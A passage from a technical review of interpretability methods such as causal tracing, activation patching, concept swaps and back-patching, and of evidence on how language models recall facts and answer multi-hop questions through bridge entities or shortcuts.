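*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a form of causal tracing that needs only one prompt. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", the researchers add random noise to the input vectors of "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's input vectors, and usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but restore one vector to its value from the run without noise.

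The experiment covered 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoration had a strong effect at two sites, the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, peaking at layer 15, and the last token of the prompt in the final layers. Restoring only MLP outputs at the first site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

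Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment but replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise. The middle-layer peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. They suspect that noise disrupts the network in ways that are mostly unrelated to the missing fact. In the task with John and Mary, the heads that copy the answer normally direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When they exchanged the names, the heads kept this pattern with the roles reversed. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that control where the copying heads attend recovered the answer fully after an exchange of names, with a score of 1.04, but reached only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead of adding noise wherever a suitable replacement exists.

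They also warn against reading too much into patches that cover several layers at once. Restoring three to ten neighbouring MLPs together gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. This peak reflects the combined effect of the whole window, so it does not show that the computation happens in the window's central layer.

### Removing a direction

Ablating a direction changes much less than replacing a whole vector. To remove the direction v from the stream vector h, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

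h' = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) · v

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), removing the part of h along v gives (0, 4). The part at right angles to v stays the same. If the model's answer gets worse, the model probably needed something along v.

But zero may not be a neutral value. If ordinary texts average 2 along v, 0 is itself unusual, and the network may respond to that. Mean ablation instead sets the value to the average, which here would give (2, 4). Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled but still prefer patching between prompts.

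### Swapping two concepts

An ablation predicts only a worse answer, whereas a coordinate swap predicts a particular new one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the procedure behind the exchange of "spider" for "ant". Let v_s and v_a be the J-lens vectors for the two words, and let V be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. The researchers compute how much of each vector the state contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest alone:

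c = V⁺ · h

h' = h + V · (swap(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, finds the amounts of the two vectors that best reproduce h. It is needed because the vectors may overlap. Take v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (5.6, 0.8, 7). Measuring h along each vector separately gives 5.6 for "spider" and 4 for "ant". The pseudoinverse gives 5 and 1, because most of the apparent "ant" comes from the overlap with "spider". After the swap the amounts are 1 and 5, and h' = (4, 4, 7). The third number is unchanged because both vectors are zero in that position.

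The researchers usually apply the swap at every position and across a band of layers, so that later layers cannot restore the old concept from a position that still holds it. To test whether one vector serves many purposes, they made swaps such as "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language or continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. A failed swap may therefore mean only that the model represents the concept in a different form.

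An edit can also work indirectly, if later layers recompute the concept from the changed part of the stream. The researchers tested for this by clamping, or holding chosen coordinates at their original values throughout the run. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping only the parts of the items' vectors outside the J-space brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 5% of trials. When the researchers also clamped the items' J-lens coordinates, the effect fell to zero, so even this small influence had passed through the J-space.

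### Back-patching

Back-patching tests whether a model computes an intermediate result too late for the layers that need it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, take the stream vector from a later layer, insert it at the same position in an earlier layer of the same prompt, and run the model from there. If "spider" appears only at layer 30, after the layers that look up numbers of legs, copying the layer-30 vector into layer 15 lets those layers use it. The model's weights stay the same, and the researcher does not need to know what the bridge entity is.

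Biran and colleagues report that copying a later layer's hidden state into an earlier layer can correct many wrong answers to two-hop questions, but they count a question as corrected if any pair of layers works. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs at each position, so some corrections could be luck. Choosing the pair on one set of questions and testing it on another would remove the advantage of trying many pairs. Counting how often the same copy turns a correct answer into a wrong one would also help.

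Back-patching could produce a correction that holds up even if the first hop was not resolved late. Liu and colleagues suggest that the deeper vector makes the early layers more likely to recall the final answer.

### When the most readable layer has little influence

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, compared probing and patching on the same quantity. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 80 layers, play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research project. The speakers had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and never stated their credentials. Just before the model's reply, a probe at layer 8 identified the partner's level with 0.79 accuracy (chance is 0.25). By layer 40, probe accuracy had fallen to near chance. A classifier that used only surface features, such as sentence length and hedging words, reached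 0.32.

The researchers then took pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's expertise, and added the difference between the two conversations' activations to the activations of one of them. They measured the effect with a probe at the last layer, on a scale like that of the recovery score. The effect was 0.01 when they added the difference at layer 8, where expertise was easiest to read. It reached 0.86 at layer 36 and stayed above 0.90 from layer 40 onwards. Random vectors of the same length produced no comparable rise.

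This gap is large, but the measure exaggerates its importance for the model's replies. A difference added shortly before the last layer passes through few layers that could change it, and one added at the last layer itself scores about 1 whatever it contains. An early difference has to persist through many layers in which attention keeps bringing in the partner's unaltered messages. The last-layer probe may also be unreliable, because probes could barely read the partner's level in that half of the network. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but they changed the probabilities by a KL divergence of only about 10⁻⁸, which is enough to reorder nearly tied tokens but little more.

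Other models show different gaps. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) studies sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave", where the reader has to work out who leaves. In two base models, not trained to follow instructions, patching worked best within about two layers of the layer where a probe worked best. In two instruction-tuned models, it worked best ten layers later. Each score is the success rate of patching minus the success rate of patches taken from the wrong sentence, which excludes changes that any disturbance would cause.

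An intervention can also affect the model's answer at layers where that answer isn't yet readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) injects function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as forming a plural. In cases where the answer became readable with the logit lens, injection usually worked best 10 to 25 layers before that point. For plurals in a Llama base model, injection worked best at layer 8, and the answer became readable at layer 24. The gap makes sense because the vector specifies the task, while the lens detects the answer, which the model still has to compute.

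### Backup pathways

An ablation can make an important component look minor because another component takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the John and Mary task, where Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that backup heads start copying the correct name when the usual heads are ablated. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023 and found that the backup makes up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.9.

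*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. It recommends more targeted interventions, such as denoising each component separately, which can show that a component is sufficient even when it is not necessary, or ablating the suspected backup together with the main component.

### Patches that open a dormant route

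Patching along a single direction can produce the right answer through a route that the model never uses. Makelov and colleagues first constructed such a case, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). In a toy example, a layer holds two numbers. The first is 1 for a spider and −1 for an ant, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both animals, but later layers would answer 8 if it rose to 1. Patching from the spider to the ant along the direction that weights both numbers equally changes the ant's numbers from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The model then answers 8, although it normally gets its answer from somewhere else.

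A researcher now patches along the diagonal (1, 1), replacing the ant run's amount of this vector with the spider run's. The spider state (1, 0) contains 0.5 times the vector and the ant state (−1, 0) contains −0.5 times it, so the patch adds (1, 1) to the ant state, which becomes (0, 1). The second number is now 1, which never happens in a normal run, and the answer changes to 8. It looks as if the model stores the animal along the diagonal and uses it.

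Patching each number separately reveals the mistake. Copying the first changes a value that no later layer uses, and copying the second replaces 0 with 0. Wu and colleagues have disputed how often such cases arise in practice, so the toy example justifies checking a successful patch but not dismissing all of them.

### Activations outside the normal range

The network would not produce the state (0, 1) by itself, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention produce activations with this problem. The unusual part of an activation is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but it makes the result misleading if it triggers a different computation. The paper proposes a training loss that helped reduce the problem on synthetic tasks.

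*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags activations that lie too far from those of normal runs. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much activations normally vary in each direction. The default limit is 2, but the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so ordinary activations in a space with thousands of dimensions would lie far beyond it. The limit therefore has to be set using unaltered runs of the same model. The library then classifies a flagged patch as harmful if it has a large effect on the output, but a patch that correctly transfers "spider" should also have a large effect. The underlying difficulty, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, is that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

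### Controls for a successful edit

A random vector of the same length shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the network at all. *DecodeShare* (2026) found that random edits had unusually strong effects in Qwen models at several layers, so researchers cannot assume that a random edit has close to zero effect. A sign-reversed control pushes the opposite way along the same direction. If both signs move the answer the same way, the direction probably does not carry the proposed meaning.

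Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, used both controls on facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue". Shu removed a component that represents how the two colours relate, then put back a direction learned from sentences with other names. In GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, this brought the output closer to its original value than putting back a random or reversed direction did. Testing on new names checks whether the direction works beyond the names used to find it. In Qwen2.5, however, the same direction had opposite effects on the choice of answer in two types of prompt, so a successful control on one type of prompt does not show what the direction does on another.

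Patches should also fail when they carry the wrong quantity. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studies a transformer whose answer depends on three quantities, N, B and D. It replaced what the output positions received through attention from the position of D with what they received in another run. The answer followed the other run when the two runs differed in D, but not when they differed only in N or B.

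### Maps that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction compares a network with a complete algorithm, such as "identify the animal, then look up its legs". The researcher trains an alignment map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back, then takes the value of one variable, such as the animal, from a second run and inserts it into the first. The exchange succeeds if the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the same exchange.

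Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, this test can match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map's complexity. The main assumptions are that each layer still holds all the information about the input and that, for each possible answer, the layer has some state that produces it. A powerful enough map can then compute the algorithm's answer itself and set the layer to a state that makes the network output it.

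A flexible map reached about 100% success even on Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task with John and Mary. Maps that could only rotate or reflect the activations were nearly perfect only after the model had finished training, and their success roughly followed the model's ability.

Testing the map on names absent from its training data is an effective check, since the flexible map failed that test. Another check is to run the same procedure on a random network. Restricting the map to linear functions helps but isn't a complete safeguard, since the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. The swap of "spider" for "ant" is less exposed to this problem because its vectors were not trained to make the swap succeed.

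## Recall of stored facts and answers that skip the intermediate step

A transformer needs several steps to answer even a one-hop question. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it has to identify a person from two tokens, retrieve what it has stored about him, and select the sport. It can answer some two-hop questions with the same steps, because a model can store the final answer with the first entity, just as it stores "basketball" with Michael Jordan.

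### How a model recalls one fact

Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced prompts of this kind through Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers. The prompts covered 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model predicted correctly. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the athlete, because many people share each name. In layers 0 and 1, attention copies the first name to the position of the last name. MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the two names into a description of the person that includes the sport. In layer 16, an attention head at the final token, "of", reads the description and raises the score of "basketball".

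The team checked this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. In one test, they replaced all later processing with a fixed linear map that reads the sport directly from the position of the last name. They built the map from the weights of the layer-16 head and the unembedding, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The team then gave the model just the athlete's name, with no question, and removed attention from layer 2 onwards. The map still produced the correct sport up to 94% of the time. So the model retrieves the sport when it processes the name, whether or not a question about it follows. Because this lookup can't depend on later words, a model has to retrieve many attributes at once to be able to answer different questions.

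Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found the same pattern across a wider range of facts. They used about 1,200 facts each for a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. They applied the logit lens at the last token of the subject's name and measured what share of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to almost 50%, compared with only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the name's input vectors. Most of the increase came from MLPs in the early layers.

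To find out at which layers information about the subject and the relation reaches the end of the prompt, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout, which sets chosen attention weights to zero so that one position can't read from another. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation first, such as "plays the sport of", and uses it to extract the right attribute from the name. Attention heads performed this extraction in about 70% of the predictions. The layer locations are approximate, because each knockout covered a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

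Llama models also retrieve attributes that the prompt doesn't ask for. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, gave the models prompts about the atomic numbers of chemical elements and trained probes to read each element's group in the periodic table. Up to the middle layers, these probes did about as well as probes on prompts that asked for the group, but in later layers they did much worse. This suggests that the model narrows its recall to what the next word requires. The probes may have succeeded partly by recognising the element, since each element has only one group, but that alone would not explain the later drop.

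One vector can hold many attributes without becoming very large. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that for N subjects and R relations, a one-layer transformer can recall every fact with vectors of dimension

d = 6R · log N + 1

Going from a thousand subjects to a million doubles log N, so it only about doubles the dimension. Each subject's vector has one block per relation, and an MLP keeps the block that the question asks for. A simple version of such a selector is

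output_r = ReLU(z_r − (1 − g_r))

Here z_r is the block for relation r, with entries between 0 and 1. The value g_r is 1 for the requested relation and 0 for all others, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose Michael Jordan's sport block is (0, 1), for basketball, and his birthplace block is (1, 0), for Brooklyn. A question about sport leaves the sport block at (0, 1) and turns the birthplace block into ReLU(0, −1) = (0, 0).

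The MLP in this design selects facts but doesn't store them. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the MLP of a small trained transformer and gave the subjects of a new set of facts suitable vectors, the model could recall those facts without retraining. In Pythia, the early MLPs supply the attributes because they have to combine several name tokens first, but later layers could still work as selectors.

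### Gradual progress on a one-hop question

Pythia retrieves the athlete's sport gradually, over several layers. The accuracy of the linear map reaches about 90% at layer 6 and levels off around layer 8. The model is recalling only one fact here, so a similar curve for a harder question is not enough to show a chain of reasoning steps.

A model can represent a fact before the answer appears among its top predictions. Lei and Cooper applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3 8B for the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is". The answer, 12, entered the top 50 only in the later layers, although their probes could read numerical properties of elements well by the middle layers. An answer can therefore rise late and gradually because the model is putting a stored fact into words.

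A model can also divide work between layers without making a second hop. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues that identifies four operations in answering a one-hop question, each in different layers. Recall is staged in a limited sense, since the model identifies the athlete before it extracts the sport, but it involves no bridge entity. Evidence that a model chains two facts has to concern the bridge entity itself, and a rising curve for the answer provides no information about it.

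### How a two-hop question can bypass the bridge

Answering "What is the location of the headquarters of the manufacturer of Fanta?" takes two hops, from Fanta to the Coca-Cola Company and from there to Atlanta. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that "Fanta" and "Atlanta" occur together 25,834 times in Wikipedia. A model trained on such text may learn to add "Atlanta" to the vector at "Fanta", along with other things associated with the drink. Attention can then extract "Atlanta" when the question is about a location, without using the company as an intermediate step.

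A model can also use a frequency prior, which favours the most common answer to questions with similar wording. Yang and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but the prompt ends with "the country of", and "United States" is generally likely to follow those words.

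Several weak clues can together produce the right answer even if none would alone, because their contributions to each word's score add up. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the prompt about the animal that spins webs.

| Clue | Added to "4" | Added to "8" | Added to "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "number of legs" | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| "webs" | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The words "number of legs" favour 4, and "webs" favours "silk". Together they favour 8, although the network never represents a spider. This route is hard to detect by deleting words. If a researcher removes "webs" and the model still answers 8, a frequency prior is the likely cause. With the clues in the table, removing "webs" would change the answer to 4, but the same change might occur under staged computation.

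### Evidence for direct links

Ju and colleagues looked for direct links between the first entity and the answer in 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, a set of two-, three- and four-hop questions. For more than two thirds of these 3,000, the entity and the answer appeared together in at least one Wikipedia paragraph.

They then compared the neurons that GPT-J uses for a whole question with those it uses for its separate hops. To score a neuron, they raised its value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and added up the effects on the probability of the correct answer. Their measure was

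overlap = (neurons important for both) / (neurons important for the separate hops)

If the model answers by chaining the hops, the neurons important for the whole question should overlap heavily with those important for the separate hops. The overlap was 2.89% when the first entity and the answer had appeared together more than ten times, and 3.41% for the other questions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, these figures rose to 3.46% and 3.61%. The differences are in the expected direction but small, and at a lower threshold for importance, written reasoning slightly reduced the overlap for the rarer pairs. The low overlap is also weak evidence against chaining, because the separate hops together involved about ten times as many important neurons as the whole question. The overlap could therefore have reached only about 10%, even if every neuron for the whole question had matched.

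Knowledge editing provides stronger evidence. An edit changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a one-hop question, for example that France rather than Japan will host the next Olympic Games. If the model works in stages, its answer to the longer question of which continent will host the Games should then change from Asia to Europe, whereas a direct link from "next Olympic Games" to "Asia" would survive the edit. Ju and colleagues attributed about 20% of failed edits to such shortcuts. These failures became much less frequent when they erased the neurons behind the direct links for pairs that had appeared together more than ten times. However, a model can also keep answering "Asia" without a shortcut if the edit works only for the wording of the one-hop question. The model then still retrieves Japan when asked the longer question and correctly derives Asia from it.

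A more direct test would check whether the bridge is missing when a model takes a shortcut. Pan and colleagues write that shortcut-prone questions bypass the bridge entirely, but they cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues that used only questions filtered to exclude shortcuts. Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B to compare how often they could find bridges that were countries and bridges that were years. They found countries more often, and models also answered the country questions far more reliably. This fits the idea that successful chaining needs a readable bridge, but it doesn't show what happens in questions with shortcuts. Countries may also be easier to find because, as Liu and colleagues note, Patchscopes can output the names of countries and cities by chance when applied to shallow layers.

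Without a direct link, a model that knows both facts may still fail to answer the question. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tests models on questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" in a world of 100,000 individuals, where a lucky guess is unlikely. For held-out individuals, the baseline models reached 97% accuracy on the separate facts, but they almost never combined them, even when they identified the friend and knew the friend's birthday.

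### Answers that become readable before the bridge

Liu and colleagues use the term "layer-order inversion" for cases where the final answer becomes decodable at a lower layer than the first bridge entity. In their January 2026 study, they also took their questions from MQuAKE, keeping only those for which the model correctly answered both the whole question and each separate hop.

The researchers took vectors from the residual stream at the last token of the first entity's name and at the last token of the question. Using Patchscopes, they inserted each vector into a prompt made of short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", which the model then continued. They repeated this three times per question and recorded the lowest layer from which a vector led the model to generate each entity's name.

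| Model | Hops | Questions | Mean layer of first bridge, at the first entity | Mean layer of answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In these averages, the order is inverted only for Llama 3's four-hop questions. GPT-J shows no inversion, although its four-hop result rests on just 42 questions. The inversion is clearer at the last token alone, where the answer to Llama 3's four-hop questions appeared first, at layer 4.24, followed by the third bridge at 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43. A person would work through the question in the opposite order, but the model may have formed the bridges at other positions.

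Liu and colleagues also counted inversions in individual questions in Llama 3, using only questions where both the first bridge and the answer were decodable. The answer became decodable first in 37.2% of 258 two-hop questions, 46.0% of 185 three-hop questions and 69.8% of 116 four-hop questions. So two-hop questions often invert, even though their average does not. The four-hop rate is well above the roughly 50% expected if both readings were random and equally likely to come early. But it covers fewer than half of the 275 four-hop questions, because in the others at least one of the two entities never became decodable.

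### Noise and answer priors

Unequal noise could produce an inversion without any early recall. One lucky output is enough to make a name appear too early. Suppose that random outputs name a common country 5% of the time and a less common bridge 1% of the time. With three attempts at each of eight layers, there are 24 chances. The probability of at least one false appearance is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71% for the country, and 1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21% for the bridge

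The country would usually seem to come first. If four-hop questions end in common names more often than two-hop questions do, inversion would also become more common as the number of hops increases.

Liu and colleagues tried to remove noise by filtering outputs according to how closely they resembled the question. The global filter kept the 10% of outputs across the whole dataset that most resembled their questions, and the local filter kept the top 10% for each question. Under the local filter, the four-hop answer in Llama 3 appeared at layer 5.10 and the first bridge at 5.88. Under the global filter, they appeared almost together, at 5.76 and 5.93.

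Filtering moved some other readings much further. On GPT-J's three-hop questions, the answer could be decoded at the first entity's position at layer 2.55, before the first bridge, but the global filter moved this to layer 6.28, after the bridge. Many of the earliest readings were therefore fragile. The filters can't establish which readings are genuine, because an output can resemble the question and still contain the right country by chance. A better control would measure how early Patchscopes produces a wrong answer of the same type and frequency.

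The layer at which these readings were taken is another reason for caution. In a separate experiment, Google DeepMind's team shortened texts to their last few tokens and compared the resulting vectors with those from the full texts. The vectors were much more alike in early layers than in later ones, so early layers mostly process nearby words. An answer at layer 4 of the last token might therefore come mainly from the final words of the question. However, this specialisation is only partial. The vectors for punctuation marks and common words, which often end a question or prompt, reflected more distant context even in the first layer.

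An early answer can also be real and still come from a shortcut. Liu and colleagues required the model to know every hop, but this doesn't rule out a direct link or a frequency prior. Ju and colleagues found a high rate of shared Wikipedia paragraphs in MQuAKE, which makes direct links likely for many of its questions. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement on questions without such links to test whether inversion is a general feature of multi-hop processing.

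### The recall-and-extract account

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by extending the account of single-fact recall. In their view, MLPs in shallow layers recall many things that might be relevant, including the answers to later hops, and attention in deeper layers extracts the final answer. Recall depends on the words the model has read so far as well as on depth, so the last token may bring up the answer before any position holds all the bridges. They describe the probability of the answer as a sum over possible routes. With only two routes, it is

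P(answer) = P(hops) · P(every hop succeeds) + P(direct) · P(direct recall succeeds)

Suppose the hop-by-hop route has a weight of 0.6 and each hop succeeds 90% of the time, while direct recall has a weight of 0.4 and succeeds half the time. For two hops the sum is 0.6 · 0.9² + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.686, and direct recall contributes 29% of it. For four hops the sum falls to 0.594 and direct recall's share rises to 34%. This growing share would fit the higher rate of inversion in longer chains. But the weights can vary freely, so the formula could fit almost any order of appearance. The formula's usefulness depends on whether the early answer affects the output.

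Liu and colleagues added noise to the first entity and copied single activations from this noisy run into a normal run. If the model's confidence in the correct answer fell, the copied activation mattered. In GPT-J, shallow activations at the last tokens mattered more than those at the first entity, and the difference grew with question length. A frequency prior based on the other words would not explain this, since the noise affected only the first entity. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the first entity.

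This result fits the account poorly. Llama 3's average order inverts on four-hop questions, yet shallow activations at the last token have little effect in that model. They have a strong effect in GPT-J, where the order does not invert. Early recall may help GPT-J choose its answer, but Llama 3's early readings could be noise or a by-product that later layers mostly don't use.

A construction by Ravfogel and colleagues shows how a transformer can contain an answer early and still work step by step. The vector for each subject contains the answers to every possible chain of k relations. Each layer reads one relation and discards the branches that don't match, until a single answer remains. The correct answer is present from the start, along with all the wrong ones, but the network still needs k steps to select it. The size of the vectors grows with R^k, so with ten relations, four hops give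 10,000 chains per subject. They also describe an alternative that keeps the vectors small and looks up one hop at a time, using an MLP whose width grows with the number of individual facts, N · R. A real model could mix the two by storing the answers to common chains and computing the rest.

### What survives without the J-space

If a model recalls some answers directly and computes others from intermediate results, damaging the intermediate results should affect only some tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by removing most of the content that the Jacobian lens (J-lens) can translate into words. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from the residual stream at every position in a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the edit wouldn't simply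 delete the answer. They used a lighter and a heavier version of the edit, which covered different ranges of layers.

The heavy version reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. Yet Sonnet performed normally on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and could still judge sentiment and grammar, pick the odd one out, and copy answers from a passage. The edit also changed most next-word predictions on ordinary text much less than it changed two-hop answers, so it didn't simply break the model. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

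The researchers distinguish automatic processing, which works without the J-space, from flexible processing, which needs it. In one experiment, Sonnet used the same information in both ways. It read a passage with lines of roughly equal length, then either continued the passage or answered a question about the length of a line. When it continued the passage, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't affect the line breaks. When Sonnet was asked for the length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S. A model can therefore use a quantity that the lens doesn't show, so the absence of a bridge entity from the lens doesn't prove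 that the model took a shortcut.

TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, doesn't fit this division neatly. The researchers count one-step factual recall as automatic, but the ablation lowered Sonnet's TriviaQA score to well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. They group TriviaQA with tasks that require recall or free writing based on inferred content. Trivia questions often describe a person or thing without naming it, so some may require an unstated intermediate step.

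The format of the tasks could instead explain the results. MMLU lists the possible answers, and the passage tests contain the answer in the text, whereas TriviaQA and the two-hop questions require the model to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. The ablation might impair this kind of retrieval regardless of the number of hops. Protecting likely next tokens wouldn't prevent this, because the answer may appear in the J-space at earlier positions, where it isn't yet a likely next token and the ablation removes it.

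If this explanation is right, the collapse on two-hop questions is much weaker evidence for staged computation. Researchers could separate the effect of format from the effect of the extra hop by asking for the same facts in both multiple-choice and open questions, with one hop and with two. Calling a task automatic doesn't help decide between the explanations, because the researchers suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space. Swapping a single intermediate concept is more informative here, because it should produce a particular new answer.

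## Evidence that intermediate results are computed in order

In 2024, researchers found better evidence that open models form an intermediate result than that their later layers use it. Experiments on Claude models in 2025 and 2026 provided stronger evidence by replacing intermediate results directly.

### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for both hops in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. This study came before the work on shortcuts by Yang, Kassner and colleagues.

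To test the first hop, the researchers applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" as a recall score. They then checked whether the score was lower when they changed the phrase so that it no longer described him. They changed either the song, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Changing the relation is the stricter test, because the song title alone may activate "Stevie" by association.

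The test of the second hop compares the model's next-word probabilities for the two-hop prompt with those it gives after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It checks whether a tiny change to the activation that raises the recall score would also bring the two sets of probabilities closer together. This works even if the model is wrong about who Stevie Wonder's mother is, because the test only compares the model's own predictions with each other.

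The table shows how often each test succeeded at the best layer. Chance is 0.5 in every row.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, relation changed | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the compositionality gap does not shrink as models grow.

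In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts when the song changed and 38% when the relation changed, compared with 25% by chance. These figures are close to the rates expected if success on each hop were independent, which are about 45% (0.71 · 0.64) and 40% (0.63 · 0.64). The comparison is rough because the best layers differ, but it provides no evidence that the model is more likely to use the bridge when it recalls it.

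The averages combine types of question with very different results. For prompts about the leader of the country with a given national anthem, the first-hop test with a changed entity succeeded at least 92% of the time in all three models, and the second-hop test at least 82% of the time. So the staged route may be common for some relations and rare for others.

Some of the first-hop evidence comes from layers that are too late to matter. In the 7B model, the rate for changed songs peaked at the output of the last layer, where the recall score is just the probability that Stevie Wonder's name comes next. The second-hop test counts the direction of an effect but not its size, so it would also detect a route that contributes almost nothing to the answer.

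### First hops that finish too late

Biran and colleagues studied when each of the two hops occurs in six Llama and Pythia models. One of their questions was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could still answer without the song or without the word "performer". They compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately.

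They used Patchscopes to find where the bridge and the answer first became decodable. They also looked for the layers at which information moves from "Imagine" to the last token, mainly by blocking attention between the two positions. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the mean layers were:

| Event | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge decodable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
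| Information moves to the last token | 10.15 | 7.45 |
| Correct answer decodable at the last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model answers correctly, the events follow the order of a staged computation. In failed cases, information moves to the last token before the bridge, "John Lennon", is decodable, so the last token may receive a less useful representation.

This contrast is weaker than the table suggests. Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B formed the bridge slightly earlier when they answered incorrectly. The researchers also used a looser test of movement for wrong answers, counting any change in the generated text, whereas a correct answer had to become wrong. A looser test is likely to detect an effect at lower layers. Each mean also covers only the questions where the method found something. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge was decodable at "Imagine" in just 46% of the correct cases.

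At the last token in Llama 3 70B, the answer appeared at layer 30.7 on average, before the bridge at layer 35.2. Under the simplest staged account, the model would copy the bridge, "John Lennon", to that position and then look up his spouse, so the bridge should appear first. The bridge might arrive in a form that Patchscopes cannot decode, or the model might do part of the second hop elsewhere.

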